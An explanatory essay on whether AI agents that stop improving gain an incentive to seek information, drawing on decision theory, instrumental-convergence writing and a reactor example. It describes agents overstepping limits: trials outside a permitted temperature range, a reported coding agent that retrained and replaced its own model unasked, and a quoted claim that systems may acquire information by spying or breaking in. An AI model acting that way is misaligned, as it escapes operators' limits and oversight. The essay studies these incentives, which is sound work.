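# Information-seeking as an instrumental drive in AI agents that stop improving

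## What do "capability plateau" and "information-seeking" mean?

An AI agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. It reaches a capability plateau when it stops getting better at achieving that goal. Sometimes this happens because the agent lacks information, and it might then do better by information-seeking, which means gathering data, testing how its surroundings respond, or asking somebody. Information-seeking can make an agent safer if it leads the agent to ask a person for help, but more dangerous if it leads the agent to run experiments that nobody agreed to.

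Suppose an agent runs a chemical reactor. Its operators want the highest possible yield, and they let the agent set the temperature anywhere from 160 to 180 degrees. The yield climbs for some weeks, then stops at 82%, and nothing the agent knows how to do will raise it. The agent can still compute for longer on the records it already has, measure something new, such as the moisture in the raw material, try 190 degrees, which is outside its permitted range, or ask the engineer who built the plant.

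No established literature focuses on this situation. Decision theorists have worked out how to value information for someone about to make a choice. Statisticians study how to design experiments, and machine-learning researchers study which examples a learner should ask people to label. Writers on AI safety have asked which subgoals would be useful to almost any agent. An answer has to draw on all four fields, and some of the steps connecting them are untested inferences.

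### The agent and its uncertainty

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) roughly defines artificial agents as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. The reactor agent's goal is a high yield, and its beliefs are probabilistic estimates of what each setting would produce. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is relative to the goal. Here, the yield itself can serve as the utility.

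An agent that maximises expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. Suppose the reactor agent gives 190 degrees a 30% chance of a 90% yield and a 70% chance of a 75% yield. The average is 79.5%, below its current 82%, so an agent that considered only the trial's immediate yield would keep its current setting. An agent that also counted what it would learn might try 190 degrees, and the value of information measures how much that learning adds to its expected utility.

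Tarsney observes that a large language model is not particularly agentic by itself. It becomes part of an agent when developers put it inside a larger system where a user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back.

If the reactor runs twice at 170 degrees, the yields will differ a little. If nothing the agent could observe would predict the difference, it is irreducible noise, or "aleatoric" uncertainty. The agent's ignorance about 190 degrees is "epistemic" uncertainty, which further observation could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that neither notion is absolute, because a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, once the plant starts to log moisture, it may turn out that moisture causes some of the apparent noise, which the agent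 could then learn to predict.

"Further observation" may not reduce an agent's uncertainty if it means only more data of the same sort, as is usually assumed. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where such data don't help at all. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. Each observation at location 0 is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin, while an observation at location 1 reveals the hidden coin itself. A learner that samples only at location 0 stays at fifty-fifty about location 1, which is one full bit of uncertainty, no matter how many observations it collects. A single observation at location 1 removes all of that uncertainty. In a noisier version, where a small share of the data comes from location 1, the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty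 into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that shrinks only when the data come from somewhere else.

Young designed the example so that the existing records would be worthless. In a real reactor, yields change more smoothly with temperature, so those at 180 degrees would give some hint about 190. But if the chemistry changes just above 180, another year of records from the permitted range will add very little, and so will any amount of computing on them. The agent could then learn the answer only from a trial at 190 or from somebody who has seen one, so the four options in the reactor case are not interchangeable.

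### Three plateaus

A capability plateau is a period in which an agent's performance stops improving even though it keeps working or training as before. The term can cover at least three situations, grouped here for convenience rather than according to a standard taxonomy.

The reactor agent is stuck within one task. It has a goal and choices left, and some of those choices would give it information it lacks.

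A deployed model can also be on a plateau because its weights no longer change. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to its input. Some industrial models need updating before long. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brought machine data that the older models had not been trained on, and a model updated on the new data could lose accuracy on the old data. Methods that let the models keep learning without this forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

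An agent built on a language model with frozen weights can still learn in a weaker sense. It can read a result, write it down and act on it an hour later. New information can therefore help with the current task, but it carries over to the next one only if the agent or its developers store it. An agent can sometimes change the weights too. In experiments that the AI security company Irregular describes in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model that future copies of it would run on, without being instructed to.

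The remaining case is a training loop whose scores have levelled off. A training loop is a program that runs a model on many examples or tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. When the scores level off, the engineers have a reason to look for better data, but the loop just keeps making the same kind of adjustment. It has no step for choosing between asking someone and trying something new.

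Incentives belong to policies, which are rules that turn observations into actions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise with influence diagrams, which are graphs that link what a decision-maker can observe, what it decides and what utility results. Analysts traditionally drew these diagrams to help people make better decisions, but the paper uses them to predict what a trained system will do. In its framework, an observation matters when removing it lowers the best expected utility that any policy could reach. This kind of incentive depends on the set-up and the goal, so it exists whether or not a particular trained agent has noticed it.

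By that test, the reactor agent and an agent that runs on frozen weights can both have an incentive to seek information. A plain training loop cannot, because it makes no decision that an observation could improve. But in active learning, designers add a step that chooses which data to fetch next, and that step is a small policy. A company might also have an agent run the training loop. That agent would be in the same position as the reactor agent, with the benchmark score in place of the yield.

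Training can also lead to information-seeking indirectly. If looking things up or asking questions raised the score during training, the resulting policy may keep doing so after deployment, even though the training loop itself did not seek information.

### Collecting, probing and asking

Information-seeking means choosing an action at least partly for what it will reveal. As used here, the term excludes longer computation on old records. Such computation may well help, since an agent rarely sees everything its records imply, but it brings in no data, verdict or feedback from outside the agent's own model.

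The other three options at the reactor do bring in new information. When the agent measures moisture or reads a maintenance log, it is collecting data, which leaves the process mostly unchanged. When it changes the temperature to see how the yield responds, it is probing, which means acting on an environment to learn how it reacts. Asking the engineer is elicitation, which also includes less obvious ways of getting information from people, such as showing them two draft plans and watching which one they pick.

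The three categories overlap in places, since a sensor can disturb what it measures and a question can change the mind of the person who answers it. Probing is the hardest to classify formally. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent would gain from knowing a variable before it decides and whether it can raise its utility by influencing that variable, but an agent that probes influences something in order to know it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper in the same line of work, gives the example of a step counter. Fixing the count at some number doesn't help the decision-maker, but controlling how the count behaves can be useful because it can yield better information. Similarly, an agent at the reactor gains nothing by forcing the thermometer to read 175, but it might gain a good deal by moving the thermometer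 closer to the reaction.

An action's kind doesn't determine whether it is permitted. The operators allow a trial at 175 degrees, which is probing, but a trial at 190 is unsanctioned experimentation. Reading the engineer's private email would be data collection and would not involve the reactor.

### Incentives, drives and curiosity

Suppose now that the agent regularly checks a gauge. There are at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

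An agent may check a gauge because it has an instrumental incentive, meaning that the reading serves its goal, whatever that goal is. It may have a learned drive, a lasting tendency to check gauges across tasks because checking helped in training, whether or not it helps now. Or its designers may have rewarded curiosity for its own sake, for instance with a bonus for every observation the agent failed to predict. In that case, new information is part of the agent's goal and needs no further use.

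A gauge on a disused tank would help distinguish these three reasons for seeking information. Its readings have no bearing on any setting that matters, so an agent moved only by the instrumental incentive would ignore it. An agent with a learned drive might keep checking it indefinitely. An agent with a curiosity bonus would check it until the readings were no longer surprising. All three agents could behave identically with gauges that matter, so it is hard to infer from ordinary performance why an agent seeks information.

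Instrumental convergence is the idea that some incentives hold for nearly any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom objected that the word suggests a psychological tug. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. In this section's terms, both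 papers describe something closer to an instrumental incentive than to a drive.

Information plays a small part in these early arguments. Omohundro's abstract lists no separate drive to acquire it. In a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. The closest the talk comes to information is the remark that a system that improves its rate of learning will perform better forever after. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also credits Omohundro with a "creativity" drive, a search for new and more efficient ideas. Omohundro mentions information by name in a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), writing that systems will be motivated to acquire it "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

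Bostrom covers information under the heading of cognitive enhancement and says that agents will tend to value many kinds of it instrumentally. He adds that some knowledge is useless for the agent's goal, that knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. His example of an organism that no longer needs to find things out is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent on a plateau might be in a similar position if nothing it could learn would raise its yield.

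The formal work offers less support for information as a convergent goal than for resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves results about when an agent will take resources, but its agent picks the best plan in a deterministic world whose workings it already knows, so it has nothing to find out. Tarsney lists information among the proposed convergent goals and treats it as a form of power, but proves that all such goals fail to rank an agent's options in many situations, where an observer cannot use them to predict what the agent will do.

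An agent may have a real incentive to seek information and still not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that something would help with many goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. The paper also discusses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that is really about information-seeking, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since refusing in a conversation has no consequences for the model, but the distinction between the two claims doesn't depend on it. A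 trial at 190 degrees might well serve the reactor agent's goal, but whether the agent would run one also depends on how much weight its training has given to the operators' limit.

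## Why would an agent with almost any goal want information?

The standard argument for gathering information applies to any agent that maximises expected utility, whether its goal is a high yield, like the reactor agent's, or something else. An agent that learns something before it chooses can fit its choice to what it has learned.

Suppose the agent must pick one of two production plans. Plan A is certain to bring 60 units of utility. Plan B relies on a new catalyst and brings 100 units if the catalyst works and 0 if it doesn't, which the agent thinks are equally likely. Plan B averages 50, so an agent that has to choose now takes plan A.

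If the agent could first find out whether the catalyst works, it would take plan B half the time and get 100, and take plan A the other half and get 60. That averages 80, so perfect information is worth 20. Suppose instead that the agent can only run a lab test that is right 80% of the time, whether the catalyst is good or bad. After a good result, B averages 80, so the agent takes B. After a bad result, B averages 20, so the agent takes A. The two results are equally likely, so the agent averages 70 and the test is worth 10.

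A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. Even after a good result, plan B averages only 60, which is no better than plan A.

### The formula and the proof

Everitt and colleagues credit Howard, writing in 1966, with first defining the value of information. For an observation E with possible results e, and possible actions a, it is:

value of E = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

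P(e) is the probability of result e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen that result. The first term is the agent's expected utility if it sees the result and then picks the best action, and the second is its expected utility if it picks without seeing the result.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of a free observation is never negative. Let a* be the best action without the observation. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. After any result, a* is still available, so the best action is at least as good as a*. An agent that looks before choosing therefore has an expected utility at least as high as one that sticks to a*, and strictly higher if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

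Others had this idea before Good. Skyrms (1990) reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Ramsey's version is closer to the reactor than the choice between A and B is. As Skyrms describes it, Ramsey considered an agent that sets a continuous control, whose best setting lies between the ends of its range and shifts with the agent's beliefs. Any evidence that changes the relevant probability has some value to this agent, because it can adjust the control a little in response. A weak test is worthless in the A and B case only because the agent has two options and the test can't change which one it chooses. The reactor agent's temperature control is continuous, but if its best permitted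 setting is the upper limit of 180 degrees, a small change in belief may not change that setting, in which case weak evidence is again worthless.

### When is one observation better than another?

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, while a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell compares two ways of looking, which he called experiments. One experiment is a "garbling" of another if anyone could reproduce its results by randomly scrambling the other's results, without observing the world again. The 60% test is a garbling of the 80% test because reversing one in three of the 80% test's results at random produces a test that is right 60% of the time.

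Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every decision-maker, whatever their options, utilities and prior beliefs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. If the second is a garbling, the first must be at least as valuable, because anyone who has it can scramble its results and act just as they would have with the second. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world and left the general question open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

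If one source of information is a garbling of another (the same signal with noise added) and both are free, no expected-utility maximiser has a reason to prefer the garbled one. This is about as close as decision theory comes to a claim about "almost any goal". But in many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better then depends on the decision the agent faces.

Two more catalyst tests show how. A lenient test passes every good catalyst and half of the bad ones, while a strict test fails every bad catalyst and half of the good ones. The table gives each test's value when plan A yields 60 and when it yields 40. It also gives each test's expected information gain, the average number of bits by which the test reduces the agent's uncertainty.

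| Test | Bits | Value if A pays 60 | Value if A pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Lenient | 0.31 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict | 0.31 | 10 | 5 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 10 | 10 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The strict and lenient tests carry equal amounts of information, but each is worth twice as much as the other in one of the two columns. When A is worth 60, the agent will take A unless it has good evidence for B, so it benefits more from a test whose good results it can trust. When A is worth 40, the agent will take B unless it has good evidence against B, so reliable bad results help it more. For pairs like this, statisticians can still measure "deficiency", which is roughly how much a decision-maker could lose by having one experiment instead of the other. *On Experiments* (2025) shows how to calculate it with linear programming, a standard optimisation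 method.

The values of separate observations don't simply add up either. Two independent tests that are each right 60% of the time are worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 2.4, because if both come out well, the chance that the catalyst works is 69% and plan B beats plan A. An agent that considers one observation at a time would see no reason to run either test.

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* explains why evidence helps in another way: it makes more plans available. Without a test, the catalyst agent has two plans, A and B. With one, it has four: A regardless, B regardless, B after a good result and A after a bad one, or the reverse. These include the original two, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of the two. A more accurate test doesn't add plans, but it lets the agent match its actions more closely to the facts. With the 80% test, the agent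 can use the catalyst in 80% of the cases where it works and 20% of those where it doesn't, which no use of the 60% test achieves. Ye proves that, in general, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when it makes more such patterns of action possible.

### Reading the incentive from a diagram

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities and utilities, which outsiders often don't know. Everitt and colleagues use an influence diagram to show how much outsiders can work out from the structure of the situation alone.

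In a diagram of the reactor, an arrow runs from the temperature setting, which is the agent's decision, to the yield, which is its utility. Arrows also run from the moisture of the raw material to the yield and to the reading on a humidity sensor. The level in a disused tank has no arrows.

To check whether a variable could have value of information, the analyst adds an arrow from it to the decision, as though the agent could see it before choosing. The analyst then asks whether the variable would still be statistically connected to the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If there is no such connection, the variable is d-separated from the utility and has no value for the agent under any probabilities. Otherwise, some probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram give it value.

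The tank level fails the criterion. The sensor reading passes because moisture affects both the reading and the yield. But if the agent already observes the moisture directly, the reading adds no information about the yield, so it fails too.

The paper's example is a university system that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. A system that sees the school gains nothing from learning the student's race. If the designers remove the school from its inputs, race then has value of information. Similarly, an agent that loses access to one piece of information may gain an incentive to find a substitute.

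The criterion shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. For example, the 60% test meets the criterion even though it has no value when plan A is worth 60. The criterion also covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect, so it can't be applied directly to the yield at 190 degrees, which the agent can see only by choosing that setting. An analysis of probing needs at least two decisions, one that produces the evidence and a later one that uses it.

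### Where the theorem's premises fail

Good's theorem is about free information, but making an observation usually means giving something up. If a test's only drawback is a fixed loss of utility, the agent should accept a loss of up to 10 for the 80% test and never more than 20 for any test. A test can also use up something the agent needs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A trial at 190 degrees would be similar if it used up the only batch of catalyst. In other cases, knowing the result makes an outcome worse. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after learning who the villain is. Ye's definition of a free experiment excludes such cases because it requires that neither running the experiment nor seeing its result changes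 how good any outcome is.

The proof also assumes the agent is certain it will use the evidence well. Suppose a catalyst test is right only 55% of the time, but the agent believes it is right 80% of the time. If plan A is worth 60, the agent will switch to B after a good result, even though B then averages only 55. It therefore loses 2.5 on average by running a free test. An agent that knew the true accuracy would ignore the result and lose nothing.

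A subtler failure occurs when an agent can't tell exactly what evidence it has. Ye describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. The agent thinks all four are equally likely. It can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, winning 0.4 if it is right and losing 0.6 if it is wrong, or decline to bet. If it looks at the clock from where it stands, it can rule out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 2, the agent is left with 1, 2 and 3, gives odd a two-thirds chance, bets on odd and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so an agent that looks is certain to lose 0.6, while one that doesn't look can decline both bets. An agent that could recognise its own evidence would avoid this loss, because it would know that 1, 2 and 3 remain only when the hand is at 2.

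Other people may also react to what an agent learns, or to its attempt to learn it. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* considers how acquiring information publicly can change its value to the person who acquires it. Suppose plan A pays 40, so without a test the agent would use the catalyst and average 50. If the supplier sees the agent run the 80% test and raises the catalyst's price by 25, the agent averages 47.5, which is less than it would have made without testing.

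*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) describes an agent that would give up some of what it wants in order to stay ignorant. The agent, Sia, wants only paperclips, and will soon have the chance to hand one over. People have analysed Sia's program and predicted, without error, whether it will do so. If they predicted that it will, they have already given it 100 paperclips, and otherwise none. Sia is an evidential decision theorist, which means it prefers the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If nobody reveals the prediction, handing over the paperclip is good news, because it is a sign that Sia has the 100. Once the prediction is revealed, handing over the paperclip can't bring any more good news, so Sia will keep it. Since the prediction is never wrong, it must have been that Sia would keep the paperclip, and Sia gains nothing. A Sia that foresees this will give up 90 paperclips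 to avoid hearing the prediction, and still come out 9 ahead.

Gallow notes that a Sia able to settle on a plan and stick to it would not pay the 90. The case also requires a near-perfect predictor, which a human is unlikely to face. A software agent is more likely to face one, because developers can run copies of the agent and watch what they do.

Some decision rules that depart from expected utility allow an agent to refuse free information even when nobody is predicting the agent's behaviour. Ordinary caution about money doesn't have this effect, because an agent that values the second 50 units of money less than the first 50 can still maximise expected utility, and Good's theorem then applies to it. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a different kind of caution, which Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) describe in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. The agent starts with the value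 of an option's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

With r(p) = p², plan B is worth only 25 to this agent, because an even chance of 100 gets a weight of 0.25. The agent therefore takes plan A, which is worth 60. If it took the free 80% test and got a good result, plan B would be worth 64, so it would switch. Before taking the test, then, it faces a 10% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 60 and a 40% chance of 100. By its rule that prospect is worth 0.81 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 55, which is less than 60, so it turns the test down. It would accept perfect information, which raises its value to 70. It would refuse any free test of this kind that is right between about 78% and 87% of the time, because a good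 result would make it switch to plan B, and the risk of then getting 0 brings the value of taking the test below 60.

Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) traces refusals like this to the risk of misleading evidence, which in this example is the 10% chance that a false good result leads the agent to give up its safe 60. For an expected-utility maximiser, the potential gains always make up for that risk, but for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, they don't always. Ye's remedy is for the agent to commit in advance to whichever plan looks best at the outset. If it is sure to follow that plan, it can take the test and ignore the result, so more evidence never leaves it worse off.

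An agent may also have imprecise beliefs, with a range of probabilities for something instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing decision theories for them. In a variant of the catalyst case, suppose plan A pays 40, the agent is sure that the catalyst has an even chance of working, and it judges each plan by the lowest average payoff its beliefs allow. Without a test, it chooses plan B, which pays 50 on average. If it is then offered a free test whose accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that the catalyst works could also be anything from 0% to 100% after either result. B's lowest average is then 0, so the agent chooses A for 40, which is worse by its own standard than the 50 it expects without the test.

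For AI agents, the most important of these exceptions are probably the resources an observation takes and poor handling of evidence. Training usually rewards a high average score, which should push a system towards something like expected utility and away from Buchak's rule. But training doesn't similarly stop observations from taking time and other resources, and an agent that overrates a weak source can do worse by consulting it, whatever its decision rule.

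### From useful to worth pursuing

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's argument. The first is that certain things would probably be valuable to an agent, whatever it wants. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some items on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but denies that the second follows from it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail.

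Thorstad's objection was about agents that care about several things, but Gallow's applies even to a perfectly rational agent with a single goal. For that agent, an 80% test that costs 12 is useful but not worth buying. Gallow also describes a Sia whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so improving its own mind would waste time. Gathering facts that won't speed up the delivery would be a waste for the same reason.

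Some people have replied to Gallow that costs will be much lower for a superintelligence, so it will pursue more of what is useful. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. That answer seems too hasty when applied to information. An agent that can read a year of maintenance logs in a minute gives up less time than an engineer who needs a week, and time is useful for many goals. Greater capability may not lower every cost, but it does reduce the time needed for a lot of reading and computing.

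Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two fixed plans, an observer should think the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent cares about looking only for what it reveals. Gallow lets the agent care about any difference between outcomes, including whether it looked. A random agent might therefore dislike looking, in which case Good's theorem doesn't apply to it.

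Gallow does find a few biases that hold on average across random desires, and two of them bear on information, although he doesn't apply them to it. The first favours choices that leave more choices open later. A catalyst agent that tests first has four plans ahead of it, while one that decides at once has only two, so this bias favours testing. The second favours acts that leave less to chance. A plan that depends on a test result adds another uncertain event to the future, so this bias counts against testing. Because the two biases conflict here, his results don't establish a general tendency to seek information. He also finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, the heading under which Bostrom discusses information.

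In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the further difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The formula at the start of this section provides one for information, since it measures how much an observation raises expected utility. But that amount depends on the agent's particular goal, options and existing beliefs.

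Developers don't pick their agents' goals at random, so an observer who knows roughly what an agent is for can predict more than Gallow's observer can. If the reactor agent cares only about yield, moisture readings matter to it only as a way to improve yield. It should take any reading that might lead it to a better setting if doing so loses no yield. Otherwise, it should take the reading only when the expected improvement in yield exceeds the loss.

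## Does a plateau make information more valuable?

A plateau doesn't necessarily make any observation more valuable, because a month at 82% yield may leave the agent's goal, options and beliefs unchanged. The value of the agent's other activities has usually changed instead.

Suppose the reactor agent can spend each hour either computing on its records or measuring moisture. An hour of measuring always adds an expected 0.1 points of yield. Early on, an hour of computing adds 0.3 points, so the agent should compute. Later, an hour of computing adds only 0.01 points, so the agent should measure, even though measuring is worth no more than before.

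This argument is an inference from decision theory, not an established result about plateaus. It also holds only if the agent can still learn something that would raise the yield, which depends on why the yield stopped rising.

### Causes of a plateau

| Cause | Example at the reactor | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The agent has no yields from 190 degrees, where the reactor would do better | New observations |
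| Too little computation | The records imply a better setting, but the agent hasn't worked it out | More computation |
| Too small a model | The agent's model can't represent how moisture and temperature interact | A larger model, and often more data to fit it |
| Poor search | The agent considers only settings close to its current one | A better search, and sometimes a trial |
| Irreducible noise | Yields vary from run to run for no reason the agent could observe | Nothing |
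| Task already done as well as possible | The chemistry allows no more than 82% | Nothing |

Missing data is the clearest case for information-seeking. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes agents trained on fixed data as limited by the range of that data and able to get new information only through trial and error. Real trials are slow and expensive, and some can't be undone, so the paper proposes that agents first consult substitutes such as simulators. At the reactor, a simulator would help only if somebody built it from knowledge the agent lacks. A simulator fitted to the agent's own records from 160 to 180 degrees would have to extrapolate to 190.

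When the model is too small, extra readings may not help at first. A straight line fitted to yields that rise and then fall will miss the peak however many readings the agent has. A more flexible model could find the peak but would generally need more data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that modify themselves, for instance by adopting larger models. They prove that such an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from a finite sample if and only if the capacity of the models it could end up with has a fixed limit. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

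In one example, an agent fits polynomials and adds a term whenever this raises its utility on the data it has. Each addition looks like an improvement, but if nothing caps the number of terms, the models can become so flexible that the agent can no longer tell from the data which of them will predict well. The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Under that rule, an agent that needs a larger model may have to collect more data first, so a plateau first caused by model size can become one caused by a lack of data.

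An agent that plateaus because it searches poorly may or may not need new information. One that only moves to neighbouring settings, for example, may settle at 172 degrees and never discover that 163 gives a better yield. If its records include runs at 163, it only needs to search them more carefully. Otherwise it needs to run a trial, though within the range its operators already allow.

If a plateau has either of the last two causes, no observation would raise performance. An agent that doesn't know this may still have an incentive to look, because the value of information depends on what the agent believes, not on what it would find.

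### Computing or observing

Decision theory can value a computation in the same way as an observation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968 work by Matheson and by Good. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, then treated each step of a game-playing program's search as a decision, like an action in the world. Their 1991 definition, as set out in *Learning to select computations* (2017), is that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual decision, minus the cost of computing. If the agent will perform only one more computation, this is the value-of-information formula with a computation in place of the observation and the cost subtracted. The agent should stop computing and act once no computation has a positive value. *Computing the Value of Computation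 for Planning* (2018) calls what an agent gains by computing "internal" information, as opposed to the external information valued in Howard's theory.

In the catalyst example with plan A paying 60, a lab test that is right 80% of the time was worth 10. A computer simulation with the same accuracy is also worth 10, so the agent should start with the simulation if it is cheaper. Suppose the simulation predicts that the catalyst will work. Running it again is now worth nothing, because it will give the same answer. But a lab test whose errors are unrelated to the simulation's is still worth 3.2, about a third of its original value. There is a 32% chance that it will contradict the simulation and make the agent switch back to plan A, which is then better by 10.

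Hay and colleagues use one mathematical model for physical samples and simulations, but they note that a real trial has the consequences of the action tried, whereas the resources a simulation uses usually don't depend on how good the simulated action is. Simulating a run at 190 degrees uses about the same resources as simulating one at 175, even if a real run at 190 would ruin the batch. The distinction is less clear for software agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies the same cost-benefit test to reasoning, tool use and evidence gathering, and notes that a tool may both return information and carry out an action.

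Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy will, on average, run at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information about the catalyst is worth 20, so if each simulation costs 0.5, the agent should run no more than 40 simulations on average.

A single run can still be much longer than the average. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second option is the better one, and each failure halves them. If successes and failures alternate, the agent keeps returning to even odds, where one more simulation is worth as much as it was at the start. An agent can therefore make no progress for a long time and still be right to continue. An agent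 that considers only the next computation tends to stop too early, because computations can be worth running together even when none is worth running alone, as with two 60% tests.

With fixed records, though, the gains from computation eventually run out. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple case that adapts easily to the reactor. Suppose a log has 1,024 entries and exactly one marks the source of a fault, so finding it provides 10 bits. An agent that has read half the log has gained 5.5 bits on average, because it has an even chance of having found the entry and gained all 10 bits, and otherwise has gained one bit by ruling out half the positions. Once it has read the whole log, it has all 10 bits and further reading adds nothing. The log contained the answer from the start, but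 the agent couldn't use it until it had done the reading.

### A second sensor

Collecting more data can level off in much the same way. Suppose the agent estimates moisture with a sensor that has both random noise and a fixed bias. The noise in a single reading has a variance of 1. The bias is 0.5, and the agent doesn't know whether it is upwards or downwards. If the agent averages n readings, the expected squared error is:

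1/n + 0.25

With 100 readings the error is 0.26, and with 1,000 it is 0.251. The extra 900 readings remove less than 4% of the error, and no number of readings can bring it below 0.25.

Now suppose the agent also takes 100 readings from a second sensor with a bias of the same size. If the two sensors' errors are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, averaging the two estimates gives an expected squared error of (0.26 + 0.26) / 4 = 0.13. The biases have opposite signs half the time, and then they cancel. Even a single reading from the second sensor, given the right weight, would reduce the expected squared error from 0.26 to about 0.215, a larger reduction than unlimited readings from the first sensor could achieve.

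At the beginning, it hardly mattered which sensor the agent used. After one reading from the old sensor, the error is 1.25. A second reading from the old sensor removes 0.5 of that error, and a reading from the new sensor removes 0.625. On the plateau, after 100 readings from the old sensor, a reading from the new sensor removes only about 0.045, and another from the old sensor removes about 0.0001. Readings from both sensors have become less valuable, but the old sensor's readings have lost value much faster.

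This depends on the second sensor having different errors from the first. If the same faulty instrument calibrated both sensors, they would share a bias, and 100 readings from each would leave an error of 0.255. And a smaller error is useful only if it might change the temperature the agent chooses.

### Models that train on their own output

Many developers now train language models partly on text the models wrote themselves. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, gives one partial answer to whether a model can learn anything new this way.

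The mutual information between two things, written I, is the expected information gain about one from learning the other. Suppose that X is some fact about the world, Y is evidence about it, and somebody produces Z from Y without any other access to X. The inequality is then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

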